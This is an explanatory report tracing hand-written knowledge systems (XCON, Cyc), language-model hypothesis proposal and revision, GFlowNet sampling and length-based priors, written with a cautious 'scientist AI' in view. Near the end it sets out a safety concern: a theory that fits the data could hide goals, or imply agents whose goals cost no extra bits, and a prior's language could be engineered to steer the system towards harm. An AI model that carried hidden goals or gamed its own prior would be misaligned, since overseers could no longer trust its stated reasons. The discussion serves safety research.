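XCON showed that written rules could be useful in industry. It began as a research program called R1 and configured computers for their manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, describes how it took a customer's order, added or replaced parts to make the order complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Digital's factories used it regularly from January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. According to a University of Auckland course text, Digital claimed savings of about $40 million a year, and the system cost many millions to build.

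The rule collections were also never finished. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about a dozen rules every working day. Many of the changes were needed because Digital kept altering its products. Wright (1993) calls keeping the rules up to date, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach. Maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital eventually developed a new rule language, RIME, for rewriting XCON so that people could change it more easily.

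XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. A new rule of the kind that Popper learns can add conclusions but never remove any. XCON's rules, however, were instructions that altered a shared description of the half-finished computer, so an alteration by one rule could determine which others applied next. For example, one rule might put each disk drive in the nearest cabinet with space, and an engineer might add another that puts a new kind of tape drive there first. Both rules are sensible, but in an order that includes both devices, the disk drive may now end up too far away for its cable. An engineer can't find this problem by reading either rule alone, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs.

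### Cyc and common sense

Getting knowledge out of experts and into a formal language was slow, and builders of expert systems called this problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Lenat (1995) argued that the same problem blocked machine learning, because a program can learn only things close to what it already knows. To translate a sentence about a box in a pen, for instance, it has to know that a writing pen is too small to hold a box. He proposed that people write a million axioms, after which the program could learn the rest by reading.

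He also hoped to fix the brittleness of expert systems, which fail abruptly just outside the knowledge somebody has written down. The standard example is a medical program that receives a description of a rusty car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. The program has no rule that cars don't get measles, because no medical expert would think to mention this.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff looked for knowledge that writers leave unstated. They took sentences like "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked how a reader knows whose head is meant. The reader knows that horses have heads and barns don't. Before entering this in Cyc, the staff generalised it as far as they could while keeping it usually true, perhaps to "animals have heads". One general rule saved them from writing about a hundred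 million separate statements such as "no moose is a mouse". The rule was that two biological groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

The language, CycL, is a higher-order logic, which means that it can express statements about other statements, such as what one government wants another to believe. The fact that people love their children looks like this in ordinary logic:

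(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

Lenat and Marcus show how a program could use this and five similar statements to decide whether somebody who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves this daughter.
2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and the person saw who took it.
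3. When people find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, they are happy.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is smiling.

Nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default, so Cyc supports its conclusions with arguments, which can have counterarguments. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc prefers the second argument because it uses a more specific fact about Fred. An argument like this is easier to read than a list of weights, but it doesn't show how confident to be in the conclusion. Cyc often produced arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true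 steps can end in error.

### Separate contexts

Conflicting statements can both be true under different assumptions, so Cyc stores them in contexts, called microtheories. For example, it can list several Jedi in its Star Wars context but none in its real-world context. A context's assumptions, such as the year, apply to everything inside it, so they don't have to be repeated in each statement. Lenat and Marcus count about 10,000 named contexts. When a new assertion seemed to contradict an old one, a tool alerted the staff, who could assign the two to different contexts.

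The contexts were themselves hard to use. In *Cyc*, a critical history published in 2025, Liu quotes a 2010 study of a version that Cycorp, Lenat's company, released to researchers. In that version, some contexts lay 50 levels deep in the hierarchy, and a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new statement. Anyone reading a single assertion must also find out which assumptions it inherits from the contexts above it.

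### What Cyc cost and how it reasoned

By Liu's count, Cyc reached about 30 million assertions after $200 million of spending and 2,000 person-years of work. That is nearly $7 and, at 2,000 working hours a year, about eight minutes of labour per assertion. Lenat's team had once estimated 80 minutes to write and test a rule, and at that pace 30 million assertions would have taken 20,000 person-years. Tools for generalising helped, and Liu suggests that later entries may have been cheaper because many of them formalised business rules that customers had already written down.

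The expressive language made reasoning slow. Cyc therefore keeps a readable version of each assertion in CycL and redundant versions in other forms that special-purpose modules can process quickly. Cyc had 20 such modules in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One stores every consequence of relations like "is located in" ahead of time, so it can immediately look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical ones. Cyc also used a general theorem prover as a last resort, but the team switched it off around 2013, after more than a million queries in a row had timed out there.

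When Cyc reaches an answer, it can print the whole argument in rather stilted English, with the source of each fact and rule. When it doesn't reach one, the conclusion may still follow from its assertions, because no module may have been able to derive it within the time allowed. Listing everything that follows is also impossible, since Lenat and Marcus estimate that a few steps of reasoning could yield trillions of trillions of new statements. A person can therefore read every assertion without learning what they jointly imply.

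### What Cyc was good for

Cyc found practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and receive patients' names with the reasons for each selection. The developers first had to add new information to the knowledge base, even though Lenat had already called it largely done.

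Another project with the clinic came closer to what a scientist AI would do. Statistical analysis had linked mutations in patients' DNA to their diseases, but many of the links were noise. For each link, Cyc looked for a chain of causes, for example from a mutation through a gene, a protein and a reaction to early osteoporosis. These chains generally implied further predictions, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patient database. Lenat and Marcus found that this was much faster than asking Cyc to propose chains with no link to start from. In their account, the hypotheses came from statistics, and the readable theory helped to test and explain them.

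Lenat and Marcus conclude that language models and systems like Cyc should work together. Cyc could check a model's claims, supply the common sense that people rarely write down, and provide arguments with sources. The model could translate ordinary text into CycL, Cyc's formal language, which would remove much of the manual work. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether "you" had touched something blue in Paris on a particular day, the result at first amazed the Cyc team. They then noticed that, in the formula, the date was what touched the blue object, and nothing stood for "you". Newer models may well do better, but a formula can look right to experts and still mean something else.

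Liu concludes that Cyc failed. In 1990 Lenat expected that by 1995 the program would be ready to learn mainly by reading, and in 2001 he predicted that it would know as much as a typical person by 2007. Neither prediction came true. Liu finds that Cyc was never tested on public benchmarks, that its known commercial uses resemble what ordinary data companies sell, and that there is no evidence its common sense gave it an advantage. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, nonetheless agrees wholeheartedly with Lenat that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world.

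Liu judges the project against its original ambition, and on that the record is clear. Lenat and Marcus defend its method, but Lenat founded Cyc and they report no independent test. Cycorp kept most of the knowledge base and the program's control structure private, so outsiders could not easily run such a test and gained little from the millions of statements being readable. It withdrew OpenCyc, the public portion, in 2017.

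### If the system writes its own statements

A scientist AI would avoid most of the labour of writing theories, since language models can already produce candidates by the hundred, as in the neuron experiment by Wahl and colleagues, but the theories would still need checking. Cyc's staff checked each axiom by hand for correctness, generality and the right context, and writing axioms faster would leave more of them waiting to be checked. XCON also suggests that checking would continue for as long as the world changes, although a system that updates its own theories could find many of the outdated statements itself.

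What a scientist AI has to explain determines whether it would leave out the reasons for its rules, as MYCIN did. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children is enough to predict what doctors prescribe. If the data also include stained teeth, and children who received the drug in an emergency, a theory that includes how the drug stains teeth predicts more than the rule alone. MYCIN had to give good advice quickly, whereas a scientist AI would gain from explaining as much as possible. With narrow data, or a strong preference for short theories, it could still end up with rules like MYCIN's.

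A scientist AI that used a neural network to fill gaps in its written theory would be brittle in a different way from Cyc. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would remain a statue after somebody melted it, because bronze stays bronze and nobody had entered the fact that a statue must keep its shape. A neural network trained on ordinary text would probably get this right without being given that fact. But the written theory would no longer show the limits of what the system can do, and a reader could not tell from the theory alone where the network had filled a gap, or whether it had filled it well.

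Statements would still interact, whoever writes them. Liu repeats a story about a natural-language researcher who represented "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward". His system also had a rule that anyone who falls into a river drowns if they can't swim and have no friends to rescue them. The system inferred that gravity had drowned, because gravity has no arms, legs or friends. In the 2026 design, the Explainer would show a reader only the few statements relevant to one question, and training would push the Predictor's answers towards consistency. This might prevent many such errors, but the remaining ones would be harder to trace, because the reader would see neither the other statements involved nor how the network had combined them.

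## How well do language models propose and revise hypotheses in plain language?

Rule learners need a person to choose their vocabulary, and Cyc's staff wrote and checked their axioms by hand. A language model can skip both steps. It can write dozens of candidate explanations for a set of data in ordinary sentences, using any concept that people have written about. Most will be wrong, so researchers usually run a loop that tests each one against the data and returns the failures to the model for revision.

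### The propose-test-revise loop

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, used puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another. One of them includes these examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 97, 97, 97, 97 | 97, 97, 97 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 33, 0, 4, 1, 2, 24, 66 | (empty) |
| 76, 42, 17, 76, 17 | 76, 17 |

A full version of the loop would treat the puzzle like this:

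1. The language model proposes a rule, such as "Remove the last number."
2. A language model translates the sentence into a short program, which makes definite predictions.
3. A scorer, meaning whatever computes how well a hypothesis fits the data, runs the program on the examples. The rule passes the first two and fails the third, where it leaves six numbers instead of none.
4. The language model receives the failures and writes a new rule, "Remove the last occurrence of each number." This one fits all four examples.
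5. The system looks for an experiment that could prove the new rule wrong. Another rule, "Keep only numbers that have already appeared earlier in the list", fits the examples equally well. For the input 1, 2, 2, 1, the first rule gives 1, 2 and the second gives 2, 1, so the answer to that one case would eliminate at least one of them.

In the study, GPT-4 wrote a wordier version of the first rule and a paid volunteer wrote a version of the second. Both rules are easy to read, and a reader would not notice from the four examples that they disagree.

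The scorer here is code that a person can read and run. Some systems leave out the translation. In *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), for example, one language model writes the hypotheses and another scores them. Many systems also leave out the fifth step and work with a fixed set of examples.

### Good rules, badly applied

Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, tried the first four steps on 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid of each pair becomes the second, then do the same to a new grid. GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses for each puzzle, condensed them into eight, and wrote eight programs for each of those. It then had up to three rounds to correct programs that failed on the examples. Wang and colleagues compared this with simpler and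 more assisted versions:

| What GPT-4 did | Puzzles solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Answered directly | 17 |
| Wrote a hypothesis, then answered without a program | 19 |
| Wrote programs without a hypothesis in words | 23 |
| Wrote hypotheses, condensed them, then wrote programs | 30 |
| Wrote programs for a hypothesis that a person picked from its 64 | 33 |
| Wrote programs for a hypothesis that a person had written | 45 |

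Stating a hypothesis hardly helped GPT-4 unless a program then applied it. Translating hypotheses into programs was also a bottleneck, since GPT-4 failed on more than half of the puzzles even with a person's description of the rule (last row). In one case, the description mentioned a "color pattern on the left side", which GPT-4 interpreted as the first three columns. Its own hypothesis for the same puzzle mentioned a 3×3 coloured square and led to a correct program.

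Writing hypotheses in words helped GPT-4 on one set of tasks but not another. On puzzles about lists of numbers, it solved 31% by answering directly, 59% by writing programs, and 69% by writing hypotheses in words before the programs. On a set of text-editing tasks, it solved 94.3% with or without hypotheses in words, because it could write the programs straight away.

Qiu and colleagues let GPT-4 write five hypotheses per round for up to three rounds, and kept the one that fitted the most examples. They counted a task as solved only if the final rule was right about every new case:

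| Task | GPT-4 answering directly | GPT-4 with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects set off a machine? | 28% | 59% |
| Translating made-up commands | 0% | 85% |
| Lists of numbers | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| Small coloured grids | 13.8% | 14.6% |

They then asked GPT-4 to apply its own rules, without a program. On the made-up commands, the share of tasks solved fell from more than 80% to almost zero, so the model had written correct rules that it could not follow. Norelli (2023), in *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, similarly found that language models did no better than chance at interpreting explanations from a rule-guessing game, a task that people solved completely. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) compared models' stated hypotheses with their success at the task. Correct hypotheses went with better performance in only one domain, and the link there was weak. So a model may state the right rule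 but not follow it, or get the right answer after stating the wrong rule.

The loop with GPT-4 also did substantially worse when Qiu and colleagues corrupted one of the eight examples in a list puzzle, and its relative loss was larger than people's. It did worse, too, when invented words had to stand for other invented words instead of familiar ones such as "red". GPT-4 tended to revise its rules by adding exceptions. After a failure, it changed "Remove the value 2" into a rule that removes 6 if the list contains a 6 and otherwise removes 2. Such a rule fits the examples better and is still readable, but if the original idea was wrong, adding exceptions will not produce the right one.

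These results are now old. ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, verified that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC, compared with 30% for GPT-4 with the loop. Although the two tests used different selections of puzzles, that can't explain such a large gap. But both scores count finished grids, so the newer one doesn't measure how often the model could have written down the rule it was using.

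### Weighing several hypotheses

Both systems end up relying on one hypothesis per puzzle. A scientist AI would have to keep several hypotheses and give each a probability. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built a small system that does this, as a model of how people learn concepts.

In the Number Game, one of the tests of Ellis's system, people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers are to belong. The system uses Codex to propose concepts in English and translate each into Python code, which lists the concept's members. Apart from a small allowance for noise, the likelihood of an example is 1 divided by the number of members. Suppose the first example is 16. "Even numbers" has 50 members and gives it a likelihood of 1/50, while "powers of two from 2 to 64" has six and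 gives it 1/6, about eight times as much. After the four examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. Both concepts contain all four numbers, but four even numbers picked at random are very unlikely to all be powers of two.

The system applies Bayes' rule and adds up the posteriors of all the concepts that contain the number being judged. After Ellis fitted the prior to people's judgements, the system needed only 50 to 100 proposals to closely match the judgements he had held back. On a larger set of 112 logical concepts, such as "the largest shape", the system explained 81% of the variation in the answers of 1,596 people and came within 3% of their accuracy. GPT-4 on its own matched people less well and was less accurate.

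A rival program searched a formal language with 28 basic terms chosen for this dataset. It took about a billion search steps and still matched people slightly less well than Ellis's system did. It also could not learn "shapes with the majority colour", because its language had no term for a majority. People and Ellis's system both learned this concept quickly. English has an advantage here over a fixed vocabulary, which is the limitation that held back the rule learners.

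The system also reproduced people's errors. For the concept "the largest, if it also happens to be blue", both the system and people settled on "the largest blue". This suited Ellis's purpose, but a prior fitted to human judgements makes a system guess as people do, even when they are wrong.

### Revising a pool of rules in Zendo

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij et al., 2024) uses a version of Zendo, a game in which players try to discover a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks. The player sees one arrangement that obeys the rule, then builds seven more and learns after each whether it obeys. The player then judges whether each of eight new arrangements obeys the rule, and half of them do.

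One system keeps a small pool of rules in English. After each experiment, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the rules that fit the results worst and leaves the best unchanged. The system then weights each rule by its prior and by how well it explains all the results so far, copies rules with high weights and drops those with low weights. A smaller language model translates the rules into code so that they can be scored.

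| Player | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 4 |
| Language model playing directly | 4.60 |
| People | 5.26 |
| Pool of rules that may have exceptions | 5.35 |
| Rules written in one batch after all the experiments, then refined | 6.18 |
| Pool of strict rules | 6.55 |

The pool of strict rules outperformed people, partly because Zendo's rules are strict. The pool that allowed exceptions was less accurate but closer to human behaviour. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that looking for rules with exceptions makes sense because few regularities in the world always hold.

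A pool of hypotheses also helps a system choose its next experiment, because it can compare how much information each option is expected to give, which it can't do if it tracks only its best guess. Suppose the pool contains four strict rules with equal weight. If two of them predict that an arrangement will obey the hidden rule and two predict that it won't, either result eliminates half of the pool, which gives one bit of information. A three-to-one split gives an expected gain of about 0.81 bits, and if all four agree, the gain is zero.

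The language model was poor at choosing experiments. When it chose them by itself, even with access to the pool of rules, the strict version scored 4.72, compared with 5.84 with random experiments. Choosing the most informative of ten suggestions raised the score to 6.55, whether the suggestions came from the language model or a simple random generator. Writing hypotheses and designing tests for them are evidently separate skills, and at least in 2024 tests were better chosen by calculation.

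Scientific hypotheses often assume that something unobserved exists, like genes before anyone knew about DNA. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't make such conjectures. It improves its rules in small steps, which they compare to ordinary work within an accepted theory, and it can't discard the framework and start again. A scientist AI would have to make such conjectures and replace frameworks as well as refine rules.

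### From puzzles to real data

*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2024) applied the propose-and-revise loop to labelled real-world examples, such as hotel reviews marked as genuine or deceptive. Its system, HypoGeniC, writes hypotheses from a few examples and updates them as it sees more. It tests both hypotheses that have predicted well and hypotheses it has hardly tried. On three real datasets, its hypotheses improved accuracy by 3.3%, 13.9% and 24.9% over a model given only a few examples. This is good evidence that the hypotheses capture real patterns, but a pattern that separates genuine from deceptive reviews in one collection may not be the reason they differ.

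Researchers can measure how many of the true hypotheses a system recovers only if they already know what explains the data. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines seven real tasks with five synthetic ones, 194 datasets in all, and tests four language models with six methods of generating hypotheses. The methods found valid patterns in the data, but performance dropped sharply as the synthetic tasks became harder, until the best combination of model and method recovered only 38.8% of the hypotheses built into them.

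Newer benchmarks make the hidden explanations more like those in science. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) starts from public data tables and generates new ones from hidden causal mechanisms. In some, an effect appears only above a threshold or only in one subgroup. In others, a trend in the whole population reverses within every subgroup, as when a hospital that takes the sickest patients has a higher death rate overall but a lower one for both mild and severe cases. Because the evaluators know the mechanism, they can check any claim. A fixed list of answers would not be enough, because a system may propose something true that isn't on the list, or name the right variables but get the direction wrong. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) also asks for free-form explanations of data with a known mechanism, and reports that most earlier tests on scientific data did not. *Before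 the Action* (2026) instead gives models only evidence from before the conclusion, with controls to keep the conclusion from leaking in.

The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) notes that hypothesis generation has no widely accepted set of tasks, as image recognition had with ImageNet. This makes progress hard to measure. Models have improved greatly on puzzles since 2023, but no open-ended benchmark has been in use long enough to show whether their hypotheses about real data have improved as much.

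Laboratory confirmation is stronger evidence, but there is less of it. Google's AI co-scientist, presented in February 2025, consists of several language-model programs that write biomedical hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. When asked how certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species, its top-ranked answer was a mechanism that José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had already confirmed in experiments but not yet published. This showed that the system could reach the team's answer from the published literature. Researchers at Stanford tested a new suggestion from the system, a set of drug targets for liver scarring, and some of the drugs they tried against those targets worked in laboratory-grown human liver tissue. Both teams were collaborating with Google.

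*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, says that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that the whole loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Fang and colleagues write that a program can check a candidate in mathematics almost immediately, but each test in biology is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question, so a system can't make up for poor hypotheses by testing huge numbers of them.

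### A system that revised its own claim

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that spent about two weeks investigating which metal in copper–zinc alloys moves to the surface when other molecules stick to it. Industry uses these alloys to make methanol. Several different language models first debated proposals, and an agent then planned and ran the simulations. The system stores each claim as text marked "tentative", "validated" or "rejected", with links to the supporting files. It keeps its current interpretation in a separate record, which the agent periodically rebuilds from the evidence so that it drops beliefs the evidence no longer supports.

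Quick estimates for 171 arrangements suggested that most molecules hardly affect the amount of zinc at the surface. The agent changed its hypothesis after slower, more reliable calculations for 17 cases showed that 14 reduce it. Later, the draft paper's central claim was that the molecule formate draws zinc to the surface on one face of the copper crystal and pushes it away on another. An independent auditing program found that formate also covered the two faces to different degrees (0.19 and 0.08), so the comparison could not show that the face was responsible. New calculations at matched coverage overturned the claim by showing that sparse formate draws zinc to the surface on both faces, and that the effect reverses on only one of them, at higher coverage.

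Readable claims make this kind of correction possible, because an auditor can object to a particular sentence and name the calculation that would settle it. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a single run with 16 human interventions, the results are simulations, and Fei and colleagues did not compare the system with earlier research agents. The system also labels its claims instead of giving them probabilities, so it can't average over rival explanations as a scientist AI should.

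### The hypothesis that nobody proposes

In all these systems, testing against data can only select from the hypotheses that the language model has written. Wang and colleagues found a correct hypothesis among GPT-4's 64 attempts per puzzle for only 49 of the 100 ARC puzzles, so even perfect testing could not have found the rule among its attempts for the other 51.

If a model writes the true hypothesis with probability *p* each time, then *n* independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

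| Probability of writing the true hypothesis in one attempt | Chance of missing it in 64 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 53% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 94% | about 3,000 |

In 2023, testing a single hypothesis on an ARC puzzle could cost $1.50, or up to $96 for 64 hypotheses. Tests have become cheaper, but the number of attempts needed still grows in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that one attempt produces the right hypothesis, and for a new idea *p* may be tiny. A language model mostly proposes what people commonly write. Trained only on medical texts from 1980, it would probably have explained stomach ulcers by stress or excess acid and would hardly ever have proposed a bacterial infection, now known to be a major cause. More patient records would have changed the relative weights of stress and acid, but would not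 have added the bacterium to the hypotheses being considered.

In Ellis's method, the sum over sampled concepts is a good approximation only if the samples include most of the posterior probability. In theory, a system can correct for a model's tendency to propose some hypotheses more often than others by dividing each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the model would propose it. A rarely proposed hypothesis then counts for more when it is sampled, but the correction does nothing for hypotheses that are never sampled.

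Researchers have tried several ways to widen the pool of hypotheses. Fei and colleagues use different language models in their debate, which helps to the extent that the models have different blind spots. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) is a pre-registered study of claims about how to design neural networks. In one condition, the model receives the results of 100 real experiments before it proposes anything. According to the title, the hypotheses that survive selection are true more often than a panel of language models expects. This is encouraging for testing hypotheses, but selection can't add new ones to the pool. People can add them, and *From Reasoning to Learning* cites evidence that people and language models together produce better and more novel hypotheses than either alone.

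The problem affects the 2026 scientist AI design differently. Suppose the Explainer never proposes that somebody left the freezer door open. The Predictor's probability that the ice cream melted without a power failure should already allow for such causes, so the final probability could still be right. But the explanation would not mention the door, so a reader checking the stated reasons would not be prompted to consider it.

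### Sampling in proportion to the posterior

Training can also change what the model proposes. If developers reward a model for high-scoring hypotheses, it learns to repeat the best one it has found and stops proposing others. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds a hypothesis step by step, for example word by word, and is trained to produce each hypothesis with a probability proportional to its score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, the network samples from the posterior. Yoshua Bengio helped develop the method, which fits the task that the 2025 proposal gives the world model.

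In the fern example, the scores (prior times likelihood) were 0.05 for dry soil, 0.12 for sun and 0.08 for draughts, for a total of 0.25. Suppose the network first writes either "Ferns here wilt from dry soil" or "Ferns here wilt because of where they stand, in", and in the second case adds "direct sun" or "a draught". It should choose each option in proportion to the total score of the hypotheses that option leads to. The second opening leads to hypotheses with a total score of 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, so the network should choose it with probability 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8, and then add "direct sun" with probability 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. It therefore writes the sun hypothesis with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is the posterior from Bayes' rule.

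In practice nobody knows the total, so the network learns it. For text written from left to right, training pushes towards this equation for every hypothesis *h*:

*Z* × P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … = P(*h*) P(*D* | *h*)

*Z* is a single learned number. If the equation holds for all hypotheses, *Z* must equal the sum at the bottom of Bayes' rule, even though no program computes that sum directly. Suppose a half-trained network with *Z* = 0.25 writes "a draught" with probability only 0.1 after taking the second branch. The left side is then 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the right side is 0.08, so training makes that ending more likely. This is amortised inference, because the heavy computation happens once, in training, and each sample afterwards takes little compute.

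In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2023), Edward Hu and colleagues trained language models to sample hidden pieces of text, such as the reasoning that leads from a question to its answer, in proportion to their posterior probability. This is far from sampling scientific theories.

A GFlowNet can still miss a hypothesis, because training corrects its probabilities only for hypotheses that come up in training. If the network almost never writes "a draught", the probability of that hypothesis will almost never be corrected. The equation has to hold for any hypothesis, wherever it came from, so developers can also train the network on random variations, on other models' proposals, or on theories from the scientific literature, as Bengio suggested for a cautious scientist AI.

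Paraphrases cause another difficulty. The network samples sentences, so a hypothesis that can be worded in more ways gets sampled more often. If three sentences all blame direct sun and each scores 0.12, sun gets 0.36 out of a total of 0.49, or 73% of the samples, instead of the 48% it would get from a single sentence. Grouping equivalent hypotheses, as is already done for programs, would correct this. But most claims in biology or history can't be run like a program, so grouping them requires another way to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing.

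## Which theory should win when several fit the data?

The fern owner took her priors from experience with houseplants. Nobody has comparable experience with theories that a machine has only just written, so a system that samples theories in proportion to prior times likelihood needs a general way to set the prior. The scientist AI proposals set it by length. The description length of a hypothesis, L(*H*), is the number of bits it takes to write the hypothesis down in a chosen language, and every extra bit halves the prior:

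P(*H*) ∝ 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᴴ⁾

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Bengio suggested this formula in his post on a cautious scientist AI as a version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations.

### Paying for exceptions

Suppose a shop has records of 1,024 parcels, all posted before noon. Under rule A, parcels posted before noon arrive the next day. Rule B adds that parcels sent to islands or posted the day before a public holiday take longer. Rule A takes 20 bits to write in a compact code for delivery rules, and rule B takes 50. A few parcels arrived late, and all of them fit rule B.

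Anyone who wants to reconstruct the record from rule A also needs a list of the parcels that broke it. It takes 10 bits to point to one parcel among 1,024, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so each exception adds 10 bits. (A few more bits would say how long the list is, which the example ignores.)

| Late parcels | Rule A with its exceptions | Rule B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 bits | 50 bits | About a billion to 1 for A |
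| 2 | 40 bits | 50 bits | 1,024 to 1 for A |
| 3 | 50 bits | 50 bits | Even |
| 5 | 70 bits | 50 bits | About a million to 1 for B |

The total is L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*), where the second term is −log₂ P(*D* | *H*). Adding lengths is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the theory with the smallest total has the highest posterior probability. A longer theory can win only if its extra detail shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds to the theory. Three more late parcels changed the odds from a thousand to one in favor of one theory to a million to one in favor of the other.

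A scientist AI would keep both rules and weight them. After two late parcels, rule B still has a posterior probability of about 0.1%. Suppose only B predicts that a parcel of medicine will arrive too late. A cautious system that ignores hypotheses below 1% would send the parcel, but one that ignores only those below 0.01% would not.

### Where the formula comes from

Bengio and colleagues credit the length-based prior to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964. Solomonoff imagined giving a computer a program whose bits come from coin tosses. The chance of getting a particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs and their predictions start with more weight. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned a related idea into a practical method, minimum description length, which chooses the hypothesis that lets someone communicate the data in the fewest bits.

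In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues put no upper limit on the length of a theory, so that the system can express anything, and rely on the prior to make long theories less probable. They also use the prior to address a safety concern, which they trace to the researcher Paul Christiano, that a theory might explain the data but also contain hidden goals. They argue that describing goals takes extra bits, and ten extra bits divide the prior by 1,024. Working out a secret plan would also use computation that the system needs for its predictions, so the theory would fit the data less well.

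This answer covers only goals that someone would have to write into the theory. But a short theory can also imply agents it never mentions, as the laws of physics, given the right starting conditions, imply people. Those agents' goals add nothing to the theory's length. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

### Green, grue and the choice of language

All these bit counts depend on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue". In one version, an object is grue if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined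 from 2030 onwards.

English speakers find the second hypothesis contrived, because they need a date to explain it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to explain "green", as grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen. Suppose a basic colour word takes 5 bits and the clause about the date takes 15. Leaving out the words that the two hypotheses share, their lengths are:

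| Hypothesis | In English | In a language with "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 5 bits | 25 bits |
| All emeralds are grue | 25 bits | 5 bits |

The odds are about a million to one for green over grue in English, and the same for grue over green in the other language. Examining emeralds before 2030 cannot change either set of odds. Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, meaning those that people have often used in past predictions.

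A result from the 1960s, the invariance theorem, limits how much the choice of language can matter. Let K*ᵤ*(*x*) be the length of the shortest description of *x* in a general-purpose programming language *U*, and K*ᵥ*(*x*) its length in another, *V*. Then there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

K*ᵤ*(*x*) ≤ K*ᵥ*(*x*) + *c*

The proof is to put an interpreter for *V*, written in *U*, in front of the shortest *V* program for *x*, which gives a *U* program for *x*. The constant is the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on *x*. A second constant covers translation in the other direction, so a change of language can move the gap between two theories by at most the sum of the two constants. Evidence favoring one theory over the other can grow without limit, and with enough of it, the choice of language no longer affects which theory wins.

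It may take a lot of data to outweigh the choice of language, because an interpreter from one language to another can easily take thousands of bits. A fern that wilts in direct sun is four times as probable if sun is the cause as if dry soil is, so it provides 2 bits of evidence. If a change of language moves the gap between the two theories by 1,000 bits, it would take 500 such ferns to cancel the effect. Physicists have far more data than that, but a safety guardrail would often have to judge events like a type of disaster that has happened only three times, where the choice of language can determine which theory ranks first.

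The 2026 paper describes the prior as "broad and epistemically neutral" and gives a preference for short causal models as an example. Bengio and colleagues require every causal model to start with a probability above zero, since no amount of data can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. They also require that the prior not depend on which outcomes anyone wants. A prior can meet both conditions and still favour green over grue, or the reverse. In 2025 they called the choice of language an important question and left it open. The 2026 safety argument also sets aside the possibility of someone engineering the prior to steer the system towards harm. One way to do that would be to choose a language in which convenient theories are short, and a reader who saw only the theories would not notice.

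### Short rules in people and in logic programs

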